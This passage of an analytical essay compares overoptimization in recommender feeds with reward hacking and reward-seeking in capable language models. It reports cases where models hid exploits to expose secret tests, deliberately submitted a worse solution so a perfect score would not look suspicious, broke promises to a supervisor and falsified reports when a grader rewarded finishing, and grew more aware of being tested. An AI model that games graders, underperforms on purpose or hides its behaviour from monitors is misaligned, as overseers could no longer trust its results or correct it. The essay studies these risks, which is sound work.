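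Two sizes are too few to establish a general rule, and later results vary. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest was less prone to it. Raychev and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on the judge. Larger writers did better with judges that answered at once. When the judges reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked highest but began to decline at about step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter writer.

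Several recent tests link greater capability with a smaller gap. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and then checked their programs against hidden ones. Strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones, though even the strongest had a gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that, among models that answer questions about images, larger ones exploited the reward less. The rate of exploitation was still 11.9% in a model with 32 billion parameters, even with the better of two reward designs.

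Older experiments in reinforcement learning suggest the opposite. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who varied an agent's model size, its training time, the precision of its actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

These findings can all be true because "capability" covers several things. A larger model may infer the purpose of a task more accurately, which helps the coding agents write programs that pass hidden tests. Longer training and finer control let an agent raise the proxy score further, which is much closer to optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues could also compare their two models at equal KL divergence, whereas the more capable agents in the 2022 experiments often reached higher proxy scores.

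Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also found that, in some cases, an agent that passed a certain level of capability began to behave in a qualitatively different way, and its true reward fell sharply. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted have no such thresholds.

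## Extrapolating from recommenders to more capable systems

A feed experiment usually measures one outcome at one level of optimization pressure. To forecast what a stronger optimizer would do with a similar proxy, we have to extrapolate from that single point, and very different curves can pass close to it.

### Two proxies that look alike at low pressure

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n searches shows how widely forecasts can vary. It gives the gain in the goal as R = d(a − b d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and b controls how quickly the curve bends downward. If two proxies both have a = 1, but b is 0.02 for one and 0.2 for the other, the gain peaks at d = 25 for the first and d = 2.5 for the second.

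| Pressure d | Gain with b = 0.02 | Gain with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.38 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | −10 |

At d = 0.5, the gains from the two proxies differ by 0.045. If gains are measured in standard deviations of the value users report getting from a feed, an experiment comparing the proxies would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At d = 5, the gain from one proxy is 4.5, while the gain from the other has fallen back to zero.

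Even a perfectly precise measurement at d = 0.5 would not determine the gain at d = 5, because a is unknown too. A proxy with a = 0.91 and b = 0.02 also gives a gain of 0.45 at d = 0.5, but its gain at d = 5 is 4.05 instead of 0.

Researchers can separate a from b by measuring the gain R at two levels of pressure d, since R/d falls by b for every unit of d. But the estimate of b is imprecise at low pressure. Suppose each gain has a standard error of 0.01, which requires about 20,000 people in each group. Measuring at d = 0.25 and d = 0.5 then gives b a standard error of 0.18, nearly as large as the worse proxy's b. Measuring at d = 1 and d = 2 would reduce the standard error to 0.011.

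The bend removes b d² from the gain, so a tenfold increase in the pressure d makes this loss a hundred times larger. Suppose researchers knew that a = 1 and estimated the loss at d = 0.5 to be 0.05, with an interval from 0 to 0.1. Then b could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the gain at d = 5 could be anywhere from 5 to −5. A small harm measured today is therefore not enough by itself to justify reassurance or alarm about more capable systems.

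Real feeds may have a d above 0.5. By the earlier count, X's ranking applies about 4.5 nats, which makes d about 2.1. At that d, the two proxies would give gains of 2.0 and 1.2, and an experiment that measured what users got from the posts could easily tell them apart. But a nat of ranking is not equivalent to a nat of language-model training, and most of the feed experiments measured polarization, which this curve doesn't describe. Low pressure is therefore only part of the reason feeds are a weak basis for a forecast.

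### Checks before extrapolating

Extending a curve from recommenders to more capable systems makes sense only if the same mechanism operates in both. If a feed's main flaw is noise in its predictions, a system that searches harder with an equally noisy proxy will serve people better, though the real gain will fall short of the proxy's gain by the same proportion. If the flaw is that people reply to posts they dislike, the forecast is worse, but it covers only systems whose score rewards replies or something similar, which might include a chatbot tuned to keep people talking. It does not cover a coding agent rewarded for passing tests, and nobody could estimate that agent's effect on political hostility from the effect of X's feed.

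Capable language models can also fail in a way that a ranking formula cannot. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A well-known simulated boat that learned to spin in circles hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that considers faking its test results but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it has not hacked its reward.

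A feed that promotes ragebait resembles the boat. The model that refrained from cheating is harder to predict, because it behaves well as long as it expects a competent grader. We can therefore infer little from its behavior under supervision about what it would do without supervision.

The forecast also depends on whether anyone corrects the proxy along the way. Suppose staff replace it k times at equal intervals, counting the first version, and each version starts a fresh curve. The total gain becomes

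k × (d/k)(a − b d/k) = d(a − b d/k)

With b = 0.2 and d = 5, a single fixed proxy gives a gain of 0, two versions give 2.5 and five give 4. Like the earlier calculation for reinforcement learning, this one is optimistic because it assumes that every replacement starts out as good as the first proxy did.

Correction also requires somebody to notice the failure and survive it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a failure they have identified, but they worry that a capable agent has too many other ways to fail for anyone to list in advance. Platforms have been able to learn from their mistakes because, after a failure at Facebook, the company and its critics can still get the formula changed.

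Finally, we need to know what the stronger system can do. If it only searches more of the same options, extending the curve is at least reasonable, and the change may be modest. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises d from 2.4 to 3.6. The gain then falls from 1.25 to 1.02 if b = 0.2, and rises from 2.3 to 3.3 if b = 0.02.

If the system can create options, researchers have to estimate b again, because the proxy will score options unlike those it learned from. If the system plans ahead, it can also pursue effects that take months, such as building a habit in the user. Experiments on feeds that predict only the next reaction don't show how well such a system would succeed.

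The curve is useless once a system can act on the measurement itself, because the proxy can then rise without any change in the option it is supposed to measure. Some systems already do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a test by the independent evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

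They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Staff who rely on unusual scores to detect a failed proxy would have missed this case.

### Later training and the pull of the grader

Højmark and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tried to measure reward-seeking directly. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts the same as one that pursues its developers' intentions. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

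They began by generating thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's code grader rewarded one programming style and users preferred another, for example single versus double quotation marks around text. A matching set reversed the two. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the copies' styles differed in the direction the grader supposedly rewarded, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

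Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not have believed them or might have recognized that it was being tested. The documents also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, which served as a control.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to tell which was which. They mostly succeeded, but the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. The model it was built from already favored the grader, so the training to please users may have been too weak.

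They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on programming style grew as training went on. Preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were just more easily influenced in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

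The promise task also gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. This time the documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing the task at all costs or being honest, and an OpenAI leadership that wanted the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
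|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing in the task-focused grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The late version was also more honest than the other when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A strong reward-seeker with a good grader can therefore look better than a weaker one, and the harm depends on where the grader is wrong. But 87% was close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so it seems fair to guess that it had assumed a task-focused grader.

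This experiment is much better evidence about capable systems than a polarization experiment is, because it concerns the mechanism we would be extrapolating. But it does not show how harm changes with capability, because it measures whose preference wins in a conflict, not how much value people lose, and it tested unfinished models that had not been given safety training.

Simpler measures also rose less. On the tests aimed at reward-seeking, both the early and the late version discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Perhaps the early version already reasoned about graders, but that reasoning affected its actions less.

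Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency more broadly. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the grader's effect on one feature of programming style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The two original models differed so much that a result from one company's model may be a poor guide to another's.

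They also report an internal measurement by Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that reasoning about the grader had helped it earn reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if the trait covaries with reward, just as gentle ranking improves a feed if worth covaries with score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, the corresponding rule from evolutionary biology, to a language model's traits. The equation adds a term for trait changes that do not come from selection.

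In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They left the early layers of the network unchanged so that the features could become more or less common only through selection. Whether a feature became more or less common was associated with its initial correlation with reward, although the size and timing of the change varied. The features levelled off while the model's accuracy was still improving.

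If a model never shows a trait, the trait's covariance with reward is zero and selection cannot spread it. So a weak model that has no notion of a grader could go through a lot of training without becoming a reward-seeker. Once a more capable model sometimes reasons about its grader, the same training can select for that reasoning, and extrapolating from the weak model would miss this change.

*Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy mathematical model, offers the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Arguments about which training pressures spread a trait have mostly been qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring those pressures.

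A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at tasks, spread evenly over its training environments. Each environment has its own trick for getting a high score, which the model tries in 10% of its attempts there. In 0.1% of its attempts in every environment, the model works out what the grader rewards and does that. Both approaches always earn the reward.

| Environments | Rewarded uses of each trick | Rewarded uses of reasoning about the grader |
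|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

With ten environments, each trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as reasoning about the grader, but with a thousand the ratio is reversed. In this calculation, a strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to catch up. The model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. However rare reward-seeking is at first, enough variety lets it dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the amount of variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

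The count leaves out an important alternative to reward-seeking, which is doing what the user meant. This also works across environments, so variety should favour it over narrow tricks too. Reward-seeking scores higher than good intentions only where the grader and the user disagree, so training can favour it only in those cases. How worried we should be about varied training therefore depends on how often graders are wrong, and a company with thousands of graders probably cannot check each one carefully.

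### Reasons to expect less harm

The o3 result may not be general. In December, vigji (2026) described a failed attempt to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project on a training course, but others can easily check it because Olmo is open. The two models' training may have differed in amount or in kind, and we cannot tell from a single failed replication which difference mattered.

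Another measurement on Olmo did rise with training. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model remarked that it might be in a test. More training does not always increase these remarks, though. They had become common when the model learned from example answers, then almost vanished when it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If both Olmo results hold, a model can become more aware of tests without siding more with its grader.

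More capable models may also understand better what people mean. On SpecBench, stronger coding agents did better on the hidden tests, as we would expect if they understood the purpose of the task. But a model can understand a request and still not follow it. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a user asked for an odd number, while attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late version of o3 recognized the conflict and followed the grader.

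Better proxies are another reason for hope, and more data should help developers build them. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, ten times as many comparisons can support about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. For best-of-n, that is enough to search about ten times as many answers, so a developer can keep up if the data grow as fast as the search.

The problem is worse with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run that reached 10 nats would bring it to about 40. Supporting the extra 30 nats would take about ten trillion times as many comparisons. This estimate exaggerates the problem, because reinforcement learning uses far more nats than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, but collecting more data clearly cannot solve it alone.

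Developers can also limit the optimization. Marklund and colleagues list two common ways to do this, keeping the trained model close to the original and stopping training early. Their Goldilocks theorem shows that optimizing a suitable proxy up to the right limit is better than not optimizing. But the right limit is hard to choose without knowing b. A developer with one of the two proxies in the first table could stop at d = 2.5. That is the best stopping point if b = 0.2, but if b = 0.02 it yields a gain of only 2.4, when the best possible is 12.5 at d = 25. A company that believes it has the better proxy therefore has a strong incentive to optimize further.

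Correcting failures should work for a while. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seekers are easier to defend against early on than AIs that scheme towards a long-term goal. Each copy of a reward-seeker generally wants reward for its own current actions, so the copies have little reason to conspire, and satisfying many of them would take only modest resources. But the paper also predicts an enormous risk of losing control once such systems are far more capable than humans.

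Corrections may not keep working, partly because a reward-seeker can learn the wrong lesson from them. If developers penalize a lie, the model may learn only that this kind of lie gets caught. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders, though they call this support preliminary.

### What recommenders can still teach

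One advantage of feeds as evidence is that they have run for years among people who did not volunteer for an experiment. Gaps between the proxy and the goal have tended to appear in particular places. Facebook's problems were concentrated in the posts with the highest reach and were barely visible in average posts. Politicians and publishers also changed what they wrote once they learned what the ranking formula favoured, which no test on recorded data could have revealed. Anyone who deploys a more capable system could likewise check its highest-scoring outputs and how other people adapt to it.

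The harms were slow to detect. Facebook gave reshares a heavy weight in 2018 and took two years to cut it. A one-month test would also have favoured a Facebook ranking with fewer quality terms, even though that ranking made users less active over two years.

Such delays are more dangerous if optimization pressure is rising quickly. For the proxy with b = 0.2, if d starts at 1 and doubles every year, the gain is 0.8 at the start, 1.2 after one year, 0.8 after two and −4.8 after three. A company that waited for users to be worse off than at the start would still see no reason to act after two years.

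Platforms' corrections worked best when they added information that the score lacked, such as the small signs of dislike that Facebook added to its ranking. But Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" because the demotion led people to open the app less often. A developer of AI agents would be similarly tempted to weaken a better grader if it made the agents finish fewer tasks.

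Facebook learned that the dislikes had helped because it could survey users on questions that the ranking had not been trained on. Such an independent measure is harder to keep for a capable model. OpenAI reports that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced results. X's ranking formula scores posts the same way whether or not anyone surveys the reader afterwards, but for a capable model, developers would need a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.
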